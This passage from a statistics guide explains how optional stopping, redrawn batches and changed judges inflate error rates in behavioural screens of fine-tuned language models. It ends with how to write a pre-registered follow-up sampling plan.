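Other choices can add to the effect of optional stopping. A researcher who could extend the sample once and choose between two correlated outcome measures, or their average, had a false-positive rate of 14.4%. The same combination arises in a behavioural screen whenever the researcher can extend the sample and count hits with either of two scoring rules.

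Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn's first recommendation was that researchers decide when to stop before they begin collecting data, and report the rule. The rule could be arbitrary, such as stopping at 100 observations or at the end of the semester. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) quote a 2012 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that misapplied this advice. It cited their paper to justify a small sample, on the grounds that an unnecessarily large one could have biased the results towards a false positive. But that risk comes from letting the results determine the sample size, not from planning a large sample.

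There is some disagreement about which looks at the data to adjust for. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) accepts that undisclosed optional stopping raises the false-positive rate if the researcher makes no adjustment, and that nobody can calculate the rate if the number of looks was never specified. But it argues that a researcher who planned five looks and ended up with three should adjust for three. This method fails if the researcher stops as soon as a result is significant, because they would make no adjustment for stopping at the first look and only a small one for stopping at the second. The first look alone would then carry the full 5% risk of a false positive, and every later look would add to it. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts that McPherson, one of the three who had worked on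 the problem in 1969, advised in 1974 that a trial's protocol should state the number and timing of looks.

### Second chances for near misses

Reinagel (2023), in *Is N-Hacking Ever OK?*, points out that the standard demonstrations assume unlimited extra samples, or extensions of results that were nowhere near significant, and that neither is likely in experiments on patients, cell cultures or live animals. Researchers more typically collect a little more data, and only when a result is "not quite significant". Tyler (2022), in *On the Power and Legitimacy of Follow-Up Testing*, goes further, arguing that adding a few cases after a marginal result is legitimate when properly conceived.

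The running example partly supports them. If the researcher extends only screens that end at exactly 3 hits, and only once, the false-positive rate rises from 3.2% to 4.2%, still below 5%. Passing the extension is also evidence of a higher rate. After 3 hits in the first batch, the researcher needs at least 3 more in the second, which happens 94.7% of the time if the true rate is 10% and 11.9% of the time if it is 2%. A pass therefore favours 10% over 2% by about 8 to 1.

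A laboratory that collects more responses only for near misses is extending the samples of models that, if training had no effect, have already scored some hits by luck. If it screens 1,000 fine-tuned models in which training added nothing, about 87 will score exactly 3 hits and have their samples extended, and about 10 of those will then pass. About 25 others will pass the first screen with exactly 4 hits. Two thirds of these would fall below the threshold if their samples were extended too, but the laboratory has no reason to check a result that has already passed.

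*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) gives the example of a researcher who has a p-value of 0.08 and can add up to four further samples, each a quarter the size of the original. If the data are normal and there is no effect, the first addition alone has about a 19% chance of bringing the pooled p-value below 0.05. The paper calls optional stopping with p-values cheating, but it also argues that the stopping rule does not affect a Bayes factor, a claim that needs separate treatment.

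A researcher can continue after a near miss if the plan allowed for it and used stricter thresholds, which require a larger sample. According to *A closed-form sample size correction for always-valid inference with optional stopping* (Schultzberg, 2026), confidence-sequence tests that remain valid however often the researcher looks at the data typically need two to three times as many observations as a test with one planned look. But a researcher who decides to continue after seeing 3 hits cannot then report 6 hits in 120 as if the test had the false-positive rate of a planned one.

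### Estimates and intervals after a favourable stop

Stopping on a good result also makes the behaviour seem more common than it is. Early results fluctuate widely, and a researcher who stops when the count is high enough reports a rate that is high by chance and that later data would have lowered.

A textbook chapter, *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, illustrates this distortion with simulated trials of a treatment whose true effect is 0.35. Each trial had up to ten analyses and stopped at the first significant result. The average estimate was 0.53 in the significant trials, 0.23 in the others and 0.45 overall. The estimates were biased even though the trials used a stricter significance threshold, which kept the false-positive rate at 5% across the repeated analyses.

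The same calculation for the screen separates two causes of exaggeration. The table compares the extension procedure with a planned screen of 120, assuming a true rate of 5%.

| Design | Average estimate, all screens | Average estimate, passing screens |
|---|---|---|
| 120 completions, fixed in advance | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| 60 completions, then 60 more if the first batch fails | 5.5% | 7.2% |

Even the planned screen overstates the rate if readers see only the passes, because a screen needs a fairly high count to pass. If a laboratory publishes every result, its estimates from the planned screen are correct on average, but estimates from optional stopping are still about half a point too high on average.

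Ordinary confidence intervals also become less reliable, because they are calculated as if the sample size did not depend on the hits. With a true rate of 2%, the 95% Wilson interval contains that rate in 96.6% of planned screens with 120 completions and in 94.8% of screens that follow the extension procedure, a very small loss. The loss is larger with up to five looks in batches of 60. Coverage at the same true rate is then about 90%, compared with 94% for 300 completions planned in advance.

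### Stopping while the count is still zero

People who want the behaviour to be absent have the opposite temptation, to stop early when they see no hits. A developer checking that a new model is not misaligned may plan 60 completions, find no hits in the first 30 and stop there. If there are hits in the first 30, the developer continues to 60, hoping they were flukes.

For a model that misbehaves 5% of the time, this habit greatly increases the chance of a clean report. The probability of seeing no misaligned responses is 4.6% in 60 completions but 21.5% in 30. The shorter test is also weaker evidence, since 30 clean completions exclude only rates above 9.5%, whereas 60 would exclude rates above 4.9%. Readers can't see this difference if the report says only "no misaligned responses".

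Reporting the upper limit does not solve the problem if the developer keeps sampling until the limit is low enough. Suppose the developer wants to exclude a rate of 10%. They could check after 29, 46, 61 and 76 completions, where a planned test would allow up to zero, one, two and three hits respectively, and stop the first time the total is within the allowance. If the true rate is exactly 10%, each check alone has less than a 5% chance of wrongly excluding it, but the chance that at least one of the four does so is 10.3%.

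### Less visible ways to choose the sample

A researcher can fix the number of completions at 60 and still choose the sample based on the results. If a model fails a screen, the researcher might blame a server problem, discard the completions and run the screen again. The model then has two independent chances to pass, and the false-positive rate is 6.3%. With a third attempt it reaches 9.4%. Discarding the first batch is worse than extending it, because its misses no longer count against the model. Simmons and colleagues mention the related choice of deciding afterwards whether early data were part of a pilot study or of the main experiment.

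Sometimes a batch is faulty. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) used 21,600 predictions about share prices to measure the effects of weight edits that other people had made to remove models' refusals. One edited model came with an outdated chat template that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła discarded that model's entire run and collected it again with the correct template. Other researchers could verify the fault by comparing the text each model had received. They have no comparable way to check a decision to discard a batch because the responses "look odd".

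Replacing prompts can distort the result much more. Suppose the 3 hits came from three different prompts, and the researcher decides that the other 17 were too bland to elicit the behaviour. They write 17 replacements, sample each three times and keep the results from the three prompts that worked. The list again has 60 completions and needs only one more hit to pass. Even if fine-tuning did not raise the hit rate, 51 new completions at a 2% hit rate will include at least one hit 64% of the time. Improving weak prompts is reasonable, but the researcher then has to sample every prompt afresh.

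Changing the judge has a similar effect without any new completions. Suppose a researcher reads the 57 misses, thinks the judge was too strict and adds a second one. The second judge needs to flag only one of those misses. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently of the first judge, there is a 44% chance that it will flag at least one of the 57.

Fafuła lists two changes of this kind among the deviations from his plan. He had planned to count predictions with a stated confidence of 0.45 or less, but hardly any model gave one. After seeing the data, he moved the limit to 0.60, and one of the two edited models then showed an effect opposite to his prediction. He also compiled his list of words expressing doubt after the run, although the plan required it beforehand. He labels both analyses exploratory and reports the planned version of the first, so readers can discount them.

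Fafuła also planned to test 40 more companies in a second phase only if he found an effect among the first 20. Chance can contribute to a first-phase effect that triggers more testing, so pooling the phases can exaggerate the effect. Fafuła stated the condition in advance and reports the phases separately. The second-phase results did not have to meet the condition, so they are better evidence than the pooled figures alone. They still show increases in optimistic predictions of 11.1 and 8.2 percentage points for the two edited models.

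Researchers can also select a training seed without reporting the selection. If the first fine-tuned model fails the screen, they may train a second with a new seed and report only that one. This is the same as regenerating the batch if the seed doesn't affect the model's behaviour. If it does, they are searching for an unusually susceptible model, and a claim about the training recipe should include the results from the model that failed.

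The least formal version is to read responses until a striking one appears, stop, and quote it. At a control rate of 2%, a reader has a 70% chance of finding at least one hit within 60 completions, and will find one eventually if they keep going. The apparent rate is also badly wrong. If *N* is the number of completions up to and including the first hit, the average of 1/*N* is

$$E\!\left[\frac{1}{N}\right] = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

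which is 8.0% when *p* is 2%. A researcher who stops at the first hit will, on average, overestimate the rate fourfold.

Stopping early can also change the mix of prompts. If a program works through a list in order and the researcher interrupts it, the sample contains only the early prompts, which may all concern the same subject. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that inspect_ai, a framework for running model evaluations, can shuffle the items but does not by default.

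### Two effects that disappeared in a larger sample

*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) shows what stopping early would have produced in a real study. Asjad used off-the-shelf language models, not fine-tuned ones, to clean up the output of a decompiler, a program that turns compiled software back into readable code but cannot recover the original variable names. A language model can replace the decompiler's meaningless names with descriptive ones, and Asjad wanted to know whether it works them out from the code or recalls them from similar code seen in training.

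For each function, he asked the model to supply names twice, once from the normal decompiler output and once after removing some of the information in it. He then scored how closely the new names matched the originals. One comparison tested whether the model used the prefixes that the decompiler adds to mark a variable's type. He ran this comparison separately on 25 textbook functions and on 20 functions that no released model could have memorised, which he wrote after committing to his analysis plan. The table shows how much the score fell without the prefixes, with 95% intervals.

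| Functions | 5 items | 12 items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.060 (0.007 to 0.132) | 0.054 (0.007 to 0.103), p = 0.021 | −0.005 (−0.052 to 0.039), p = 0.65, 25 items |
| Newly written | 0.049 (0.014 to 0.084) | 0.031 (0.005 to 0.056), p = 0.034 | 0.019 (−0.004 to 0.042), p = 0.123, 20 items |

A researcher who stopped at 12 items would have found a significant effect in both sets of functions and had a plausible explanation of how the model used the prefixes. With all the items, neither effect was significant, and the one for textbook functions had changed sign. Even at 12 items there was reason for caution, because neither comparison was a primary one and neither effect remained significant after correction for the study's six comparisons.

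Asjad had a reason to extend the study regardless of the size of any effect. His plan called for five items and a p-value below 0.05 on a signed-rank test, which uses the direction and relative size of each item's difference. With five items, the smallest p-value this test can give is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, so the study could not have met its criterion. He registered an extension to 12 items and then another to the full set.

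The researcher's rule for the last extension was to add every function not already among the 12, so he could not choose which items to include or stop partway when a result looked favourable. Before running it, he committed to reporting a changed conclusion as prominently as a confirmed one. He printed the earlier figures beside the later ones. When he repeated the study with a model from another company, he called it a registered replication because he had written the plan for the repeat after seeing the first model's results.

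The first five functions also gave a poor estimate of how large the study had to be. From their spread, Asjad projected that 12 textbook functions would let him detect an effect of 0.065 with 80% power when he both removed the prefixes and scrambled the variable names. The added functions varied more than the first five, and the smallest detectable effect with 12 functions was 0.133, about twice the projection. Even with all 25 functions it was 0.071, whereas the original spread implied 0.045. The projection therefore understated the number of functions needed by a factor of about 2.5.

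An error of this size is unsurprising. If the differences are normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from five items has a 95% interval from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The required sample size is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so the top of that interval implies a sample more than 20 times as large as the bottom does. A researcher who plans an extension from a small pilot should assume a larger spread than the pilot showed.

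Asjad also had to regenerate part of his data after a file-handling accident destroyed the individual results for the newly written functions. He registered a second run with identical inputs, committed to reporting both sets of figures, and made 128 new calls to the model. His main conclusions did not change, but the prefix effect at 12 items was significant in only one of the two runs, and the smallest detectable effect from removing everything rose from 0.039 to 0.056. The full set of functions later gave 0.047, but he claims only 0.056 because the lower figure comes from a single run.

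## Whether the stopping rule matters in a Bayesian analysis

The false-positive rates in the previous section describe how a procedure would perform over many repetitions. A Bayesian analysis instead works out how a researcher's beliefs should change given the one dataset they have. On this view, someone who extends a failed screen and ends with 6 hits in 120 has the same evidence as someone who planned 120 completions from the start and got 6 hits. Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963), in *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research*, told psychologists that they could keep collecting data until they had settled the point or their time, money or patience ran out.

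### The same data under two plans

The argument depends on the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data treated as a function of the unknown rate *p*. The likelihood principle is that this function contains all the evidence an experiment provides about the unknown quantity (Berger and Wolpert, 1988, *The Likelihood Principle*). *Statistical Inference Lecture Two* (Shaw, 2022) gives a formal version, in which two results are equal evidence if their likelihoods differ only by a constant factor. Bayes' theorem satisfies the principle automatically, because the posterior is the prior times the likelihood, rescaled to add up to 1, and the rescaling removes any constant factor.

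Suppose two researchers each have 3 hits in 60 completions. The first planned 60 completions. The second planned to stop at the third hit, which happened to be the sixtieth completion. Their likelihoods are

$$L_1(p) = 34{,}220\,p^3(1-p)^{57}, \qquad L_2(p) = 1{,}711\,p^3(1-p)^{57}$$

The second constant is smaller because the last completion has to be a hit, which leaves only two hits to place among the first 59. The likelihood ratio comparing a true rate of 2% with a true rate of 10% is 1.03 in both cases.

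The p-values against a rate of 10% are different. For the first researcher, the p-value is the probability of three or fewer hits in 60. For the second, it is the probability that the third hit takes 60 completions or more, which means at most two hits in the first 59:

$$P(X_{60} \le 3) = 0.137, \qquad P(X_{59} \le 2) = 0.057$$

The gap is the probability of three hits in the first 59 completions followed by a miss. That outcome counts towards the first researcher's p-value but not the second's, because the second researcher would already have stopped. This difference can change the conclusion. If the third hit had come on completion 62, the second researcher's p-value would have been 0.049, low enough to exclude a rate of 10%, while a researcher who had planned 62 completions would have had a p-value of 0.121, too high to exclude it. Against the control rate of 2%, the two plans give the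 same p-value, because reaching the third hit by completion 60 is the same event as getting at least three hits in 60.

The same cancellation applies to more complicated plans. If the decision to continue depends only on the data so far, it multiplies the likelihood by a factor that does not contain *p*. Berger and Wolpert use the name Stopping Rule Principle for the resulting claim that the reason for stopping is irrelevant to the evidence.

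Defenders of the likelihood principle cite a result that Allan Birnbaum published in 1962. He derived the principle from two ideas that most statisticians accept more readily. The first is that a sufficient statistic summarises the evidence in an experiment. The second is that experiments nobody performed should not affect the conclusions. For example, if a coin toss decides which of two equally good laboratories analyses a sample, the accuracy of the laboratory that never received it seems irrelevant.

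In a discussion recorded in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), Peter Armitage agreed that posterior probabilities do not depend on the stopping rule, but he counted this against Bayesian methods. Armitage, who later helped to calculate the effect of repeated significance tests, was concerned about an investigator who deliberately stops once the data have moved far enough from a hypothesis. Berger and Wolpert examine an experimenter who samples until the average is, say, two standard errors from zero. With unlimited data this is certain to happen even if the true value is zero, and the usual 95% interval will then exclude zero.

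They reply that values near the observed average fit the data much better than zero does, so it is reasonable to exclude zero unless it was especially plausible beforehand. If it was, the prior should give zero its own share of probability. In a large sample, zero can then remain quite plausible even when the average is three standard errors away. In behavioural screens, the prior should usually give the control rate its own share of probability in the same way.

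Both sides agree that an ordinary p-value has to account for the stopping rule. *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025), which takes Armitage's side, includes every look at the data up to the stopping point when calculating the significance level. Berger and Wolpert, on the other side, accept that anyone who uses such error rates has to include the stopping rule. A researcher who extends a failed screen therefore cannot cite the likelihood principle to justify an uncorrected p-value.

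### Calibration on average and errors at a fixed rate

In 2014, the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder tested the Bayesian claim by simulation. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) repeats and extends his work. In one version, half of the 40,000 simulated experiments had a true mean of zero, and each of the others had a mean drawn from the prior. Sampling continued until the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction, or until there were 25 observations. The odds remained calibrated, meaning that among experiments that ended with odds of 3.5 to 1 for one hypothesis, about 3.5 times as many came from that hypothesis as from the other.

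This kind of calibration is an average over the prior, so the error rate can still be high at the true rate the researcher cares about. Suppose the researcher compares the 2% control rate with an alternative in which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. They check the Bayes factor after every completion and stop when it reaches 10 in favour of the control rate, or after 60 completions. Twelve completions without a hit are enough to reach 10, because that result has a probability of 78.5% at the control rate and 7.7% on average under the alternative. The table shows how often the researcher would report a Bayes factor of at least 10 in favour of the control rate.

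| True rate | Checking after every completion | Checking once, after 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95.9% | 88.1% |
| 5% | 73.0% | 41.7% |
| 10% | 35.3% | 5.3% |
| Drawn evenly from 0% to 100% | 9.4% | 4.9% |

The first and last rows confirm the calibration, since 95.9% is about ten times 9.4%. But if the true rate is 10%, repeated checks raise the chance of strong evidence for the wrong hypothesis from 5.3% to 35.3%. This doesn't show in the average, because most of the rates in the prior would produce a hit almost immediately.

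The problem is much smaller if the alternative is a rate of exactly 10%. If a model's true rate is 10% and the results are checked after every completion, the likelihood ratio reaches 10 in favour of 2% in only 7.4% of screens. No stopping rule can raise that share above 10%, because datasets with a ratio of at least 10 are together at most a tenth as probable under a true rate of 10% as under 2%. E-values extend this guarantee to more complicated hypotheses.

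de Heide and Grünwald found the same weakness in a popular Bayesian version of the t-test. Their example is a fertiliser that may change the height of wheat, with a Cauchy distribution as the default prior for the size of the effect. When they drew the true effect from this prior, the posterior odds were calibrated even with optional stopping. When they fixed the true average at 1.3 metres, against 1 metre without the fertiliser, calibration was slightly off with a fixed sample of 10. With optional stopping it was much worse, and the reported odds overstated the evidence on average.

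A researcher whose prior really describes their beliefs might accept errors at particular rates in exchange for good performance on average. But default priors rarely describe anyone's beliefs. De Heide and Grünwald point out that the standard Cauchy prior gives a probability of more than one in twenty that a fertiliser will make two-metre corn grow to eight metres or more. They conclude that optional stopping is usually a problem for people who choose priors by convention or convenience, which includes most users of Bayes factors.

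Some default priors change with the sampling plan. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice when little is known, is proportional to $p^{-1/2}(1-p)^{-1/2}$ for a fixed number of completions and to $p^{-1}(1-p)^{-1/2}$ for sampling until a fixed number of hits. With 3 hits in 60, the posterior mean is 5.7% under the first plan and 5.0% under the second, although the likelihoods have the same shape. The second prior also integrates to infinity, so nobody can draw true rates from it to repeat Rouder's check. A researcher who uses Jeffreys' prior and changes the plan halfway through has no clear rule for which version to use.

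### When the missing data matter

The stopping rule drops out of the likelihood only if the analysis includes all the data the researcher used to decide when to stop. Suppose a researcher discards a first batch of 60 because it fails, then gets 4 hits in a second batch of 60. The second batch alone favours a true rate of 10% over 2% by 5.3 to 1. If readers also know that the first batch failed, but not how many hits it had, the combined evidence favours 2% by about 4 to 3. If they know that the first batch had no hits, it favours 2% by 31 to 1.

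Sometimes readers know that the researcher would have repeated a failed screen once and reported whichever batch passed, but not whether the 4 hits came from the first attempt or the second. The likelihood then has to allow for both possibilities, which lowers the likelihood ratio in favour of 10% from 5.3 to about 3.1. In this case even a Bayesian needs to know the researcher's plan, because it affects the probability of the report.

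Berger and Wolpert describe another case in which the sample size is itself informative. An unknown rate is either 49%, in which case observations arrive once a second, or 51%, in which case they arrive once an hour. If an experiment lasts just over a minute and yields 60 observations, the speed of arrival is much stronger evidence about the rate than the results are. A behavioural screen with a time limit could have a similar problem if responses that show the behaviour take longer to generate. The remedy is to record the times, including those of unfinished responses, and treat them as data.

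By contrast, a fault that could have affected the data but did not leaves the likelihood unchanged. In an example by John Pratt, which Berger and Wolpert retell, a statistician analyses 25 measurements, all below 100, from an instrument that reads only up to 100. The experimenter had intended to switch to a second instrument for higher readings, but it turns out to have been broken. The statistician insists on a new analysis because the confidence interval's coverage has changed, but the likelihood is the same because no measurement was lost.

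### optstop and its evidence

Evaluation software now uses the Stopping Rule Principle to save computing time. The UK AI Security Institute's Python package optstop, which Toby Pilditch describes in *Knowing When to Stop* (August 2026), stops an evaluation when the 97% credible interval for the model's success rate is narrower than a width the user chooses, such as 5 percentage points (about 2.5 either way). The package applies this rule to repeated answers to one prompt and to a model's average on a whole task. A second rule ends the sampling if the interval is still too wide but has almost stopped shrinking.

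When successes are rare, a run of failures makes the interval narrow before the first success has had much chance to appear. If the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by a caution factor, 5 by default, before comparing it with the target. For a target of 5 points, the interval must then be narrower than 1 point.

Pilditch validated optstop in nine settings, one for each combination of score type (yes-or-no, ordered categories or continuous) and performance level (low, medium or high). Each setting had about 200 test items with ten attempts per item. He ran every attempt and recorded where optstop would have stopped, so he could compare the shortened and full results from the same run. Optstop would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the attempts. On a scale from 0 to 1, stopping early changed the scores by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.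 Item by item, six settings met his standard for equivalence and three were undecided. In a pooled analysis, he estimated that the average effect of stopping early was between −0.002 and +0.003.

These results are good evidence that early stopping preserved the average scores in those settings. They don't test the caution factor, because by default it applies only to estimates below 1%, and the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested the factor on simulated data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without it, sampling stopped after 120 attempts with an estimate of 2.7%. With it, sampling continued to 910 attempts and the estimate was 0.8%. But for this test he raised the limit from 1% to 10%. If the package compares the early estimate of 2.7% with the limit, the factor would not have taken effect at the default setting.

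The package guarantees the width of its intervals but not how often they contain the true rate. In simulations with a fixed number of items, its 94% intervals contained the true average only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to small samples and to the indirect way the model estimates the average. But most of the gap probably arises because the interval is for the average success rate on the items tested, while the simulation compared it with the average for all items of that kind. With the simulation's settings, leaving out the variation between items makes the interval about 29% too narrow and would reduce coverage to about 82%.

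The Bayesian justification also depends on the prior. For a single item, optstop uses a prior that changes with the data, and Pilditch acknowledges that the Stopping Rule Principle does not strictly apply in that case. For a whole task the prior is fixed, but by default it assigns only about 7% probability to a typical success rate below 10%. Rates in behavioural screens are usually in that range, so good calibration averaged over this prior is little evidence of good calibration at those rates. Users can set a more suitable prior from earlier results.

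Finally, optstop assumes that the items appear in random order and that the results within each group are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information.

### Does stopping on precision favour a result?

When the rate is close to 50%, a stopping rule based on precision hardly depends on the number of hits, because one more or fewer barely changes the width of the interval. Near zero, it does depend on the number of hits, because fewer hits make the interval narrower. For 60 completions, the 95% Wilson interval is 6.0 percentage points wide with no hits, 8.6 with one, 10.4 with two and 12.0 with three.

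Suppose the researcher stops after 60 completions if this interval is narrower than 10 points, and otherwise adds 60 more. They will stop early only if they see no hits or one hit, which are exactly the counts that exclude a rate of 10%. A developer who hoped to find no misbehaviour would stop at the same counts.

The resulting distortion is modest. If the true rate is 5%, the average estimate is 4.6%. If the true rate is 10%, the chance of wrongly excluding it is 4.6%, compared with 3.8% for a planned screen of 120. The rule does not increase false positives, because a screen that stops early has too few hits to pass. In Pilditch's validation, the low-performance cell with yes-or-no scores also scored lower when sampling stopped early. The difference was 0.6 points, but the uncertainty ranges from 2.5 points lower to 1.0 point higher, which includes no difference.

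Stopping on precision is therefore safer than stopping at the first significant result, but it tends to favour the conclusion that a rare behaviour is absent. The caution factor counteracts this, but by default it applies only to estimates below 1%. A researcher who wants to distinguish 2% from 10% would need to raise that limit, as Pilditch did in his simulation, and check how the rule performs at both rates.

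## What to fix before generating more responses

Further analysis can't settle what 3 hits in 60 mean, so the researcher needs new completions. Before generating any, the researcher finishes a written plan for them, called a successor sampling specification. Unlike the plan for the first screen, this one may use everything the researcher learned from the first 60 completions, because the completions that will decide the new verdict don't exist yet.

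### Why the plan has to come before generation

People who study existing records, such as hospital data, can only register a plan before the analysis. With language models, that is too late.

Completions cost very little. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) ran a model with 31 billion parameters on 4,800 problems in under 18 minutes for 75 US cents. Each answer was a single letter, but a few dozen short paragraphs are also cheap.

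A researcher can therefore generate a batch of completions, delete it and generate another without anyone else knowing, whereas patients and staff would notice if a hospital ran a clinical trial twice.

If a plan covers only the analysis, the researcher can apply it to any of these batches. Suppose the researcher registers a threshold of 4 hits in 60, privately generates 20 batches and analyses one of them as registered. Even if fine-tuning added nothing, there is a 48% chance that at least one of the 20 reaches the threshold. A researcher who would prefer to report that the behaviour is absent has a 24% chance of getting at least one batch with at most one hit, even if the true rate is 10%.

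The plan therefore has to specify how many completions will count, for which prompts and with which random seeds, so that a second batch would not match the plan. Repeating the run will rarely reproduce the text exactly, since the same seed can give different text when a server groups requests differently, but the responses should be similar. The seeds must also be outside the researcher's control, because otherwise they could try 20 seeds in private and register the one that gave the best batch.

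Papers use the word "before" in several senses. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) defines an amendment made "before computation" as one that preceded its analysis, though the data were already on disk. This stops a researcher from choosing an analysis by its result, but not from choosing the data. *One Run Is Not Enough* (Passos Renor, 2026) tests whether a coding agent works better when reminded of its last finding. Passos Renor settled the final form of the main comparison five minutes before the first results entered the project's public history. The runs must have finished before those results were entered, so the order of the two entries can't show that nobody had seen the results. The paper lists the change as a deviation from its plan.

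Researchers can change a fixed plan at any time until generation starts. This helps if they worry about losing flexibility, since they may learn most about a model by reading its responses and following up what they notice. *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* (2026), which trained add-ons for language models on the models' own solutions, amended its plan nine times in ten days. One evaluation was delayed four days, partly because no processor was free, and the author revised the rules for interpreting it during the delay, before sending the model any requests. Researchers can also cancel planned work. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), on how models decide consumer complaints, registered an extension to 4,000 complaints, then dropped it before generating any new data and reported doing so.

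The researcher gives up the freedom to change the test partway through a batch. If the responses look strange, they finish the batch, report its result and investigate the strangeness with fresh completions. Completions are easy to generate, which makes redrawing a batch tempting but also makes it easy to start a new one. The restriction is a greater burden when the follow-up test includes new training runs, which can take days.

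### What to write down

The researcher first states the question that the first screen left open, because it determines what to sample. They then identify the exact checkpoint, ideally by a hash of its weights. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file is altered.

The plan should include the full text of every prompt. If the question concerns prompts of this kind, the researcher writes new ones under the same instructions as the old. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, did something similar with two models, without fine-tuning them. One experiment used 5 versions of a share-trading scenario, and its registered rerun used 24 versions with the same wording of the conditions. Shkolnikov's analysis treats each version as one observation, so the number of versions had limited the sample, and the rerun increased that number.

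The next things to fix are the number of completions per prompt and the number of training runs, with a commitment to report every run. *Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) sets a rule of never adding seeds after seeing data. That study involved no fine-tuning either. It tested whether editing the activations of a small transformer from earlier work would make the model use information it normally ignores. The harm comes from adding seeds to an analysis after disappointing results, so new training runs are acceptable in a follow-up study that is planned and judged separately. Xun's rule, read literally, would forbid those runs too.

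The sampling settings include the temperature, the system prompt, the maximum length, the software version and the number of requests the server handles at once. The researcher records the judge's model version, instructions and cut-offs.

Exclusion rules need to distinguish failed calls from empty or garbled responses. When a call fails and the server returns no text, the researcher can usually repeat it with the same seed. But fine-tuning may have caused an empty or garbled response. *IatroBench* registered a plan to exclude empty outputs, but its analysis gave those from GPT-5.2 a high score for harmful omission. Under the registered analysis, which also averaged the scores by scenario, GPT-5.2 was the only one of the six models that did not reach significance (p = 0.08).

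Software faults raise the same issue. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports four registered studies around a model tuned for longevity research. In the third, the team could change the plan only by a written addendum. Any repair that altered the requests, their order, the parsing or the scoring required a new namespace, which would separate results from before and after the repair. No such repair was needed.

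The plan should also assign a verdict to every possible result. Xun wrote out the sentences to publish for each outcome. In one experiment, a detector was meant to decide when to edit the activations, but it never fired in the 2,400 cases that needed an edit, so the experiment could not test whether the edits worked. Xun registered an amendment that removed the detector and defined the possible outcomes, including one for intermediate results and others for inconclusive data. The edits moved the model in the right direction but fell far short of the target. Under the amendment, that outcome meant the larger experiment planned next would not be run.

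These pre-written sentences did not prevent every mistake. Xun's first note on the detector experiment blamed the edits, but the software had never applied them. Both the note and its correction remain in the log. The first verdict of a behavioural screen should likewise stay on record, whatever the follow-up screen finds. The researcher should also state how they will use the first data and whether the new verdict depends on that data.

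Finally, the plan needs a limit on further successors. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026), on training models further in Nepali, lists at least six amendments, several of them written after all the earlier results but before the new runs. The first ruled out tuning the learning rate on results, yet the fifth and sixth added a second learning rate after the results were in. The paper discloses all this, but a reader can't tell how many more amendments would have followed if the last results had been different.

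### How many completions

The size should follow from the smallest rate that matters, not from the observed 5%. Call the control rate *p*₀ and the smallest rate that matters *p*₁. For a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 90%, the normal approximation gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 1.282\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

The first term in the numerator sets the threshold far enough above the control rate to limit false positives. The second adds enough distance for a model with a true rate of *p*₁ to score above the threshold 90% of the time.

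Against a control rate of 2%, the formula gives 59 completions if the smallest rate that matters is 10%, and about five times as many (289) if it is 5%.

Both numbers need an exact check, because hits come in whole numbers. With 289 completions, the lowest threshold that keeps false positives under 5% is 11 hits, and a model with a true rate of 5% reaches it only 86% of the time. The smallest sample with 90% power is 306 completions, for which the threshold is still 11 hits.

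These figures are for independent completions. With three completions per prompt and an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.6, which raises the number of completions needed from 306 to about 490, from 164 prompts. Resampling the original 20 prompts could never provide as much information as 306 independent completions. The binomial threshold also needs adjusting, because clustered hits make high counts more common. Sampling each new prompt only once avoids both adjustments but requires 306 prompts.

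The researcher in the example had settled on 10% and should keep it. Lowering it to 5% because the first batch came out at 5% would make the question depend on the result. If 5% matters for a separate reason, such as a plan to release the model to many more users, the researcher can design a new screen for that rate. The first screen's result for 10% would still be "undecided".

The follow-up screen should be able to establish that a behaviour is absent as well as detect it. With 65 completions, the screen has 90% power to detect a true rate of 10%, but when the true rate is 2%, it correctly classifies the behaviour as absent only 86% of the time. The smallest sample that reaches 90% for both is 78 completions.

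In 2015, Uri Simonsohn proposed a different way to choose the sample size for a replication, called "small telescopes". Its benchmark is the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. He recommended 2.5 times the original sample, which gives the replication about an 80% chance of ruling out the benchmark if the true effect is zero. For the 60-completion screen, the benchmark is a true rate of about 4.8%, and the new sample would be 150 completions. But the 80% figure comes from comparing the averages of two groups. If this model's true rate is 2%, 150 completions would have only a 42% chance of excluding a rate of 4.8%.

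Simonsohn's approach is useful when nobody has said how large an effect would matter, because the size of the original study gives some indication of what the researchers were looking for. A researcher who decided in advance on the smallest rate that would matter has a better target. Setting the new sample size as a multiple of the first also carries over any mistake in the first size.

### A specification for the three hits

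The following specification asks whether the model reaches a rate of 10% on prompts of this kind.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| First result | 3 hits in 60, "undecided"; this verdict stays in the report |
| Question | Does this model show the behaviour in at least 10% of its responses to prompts of this kind? |
| Model | The same checkpoint, identified by a hash of its weights; no new training runs, so no claim about the recipe |
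| Prompts | 78 new prompts, written under the same instructions as the first 20, without near-duplicates; full list attached |
| Completions | One per prompt, 78 in total, with no early stop |
| Comparison model | Five completions per prompt, generated and scored before the fine-tuned model's |
| Positive control | One completion per prompt from a model that acquired the behaviour in the same way; it must score at least 5 hits |
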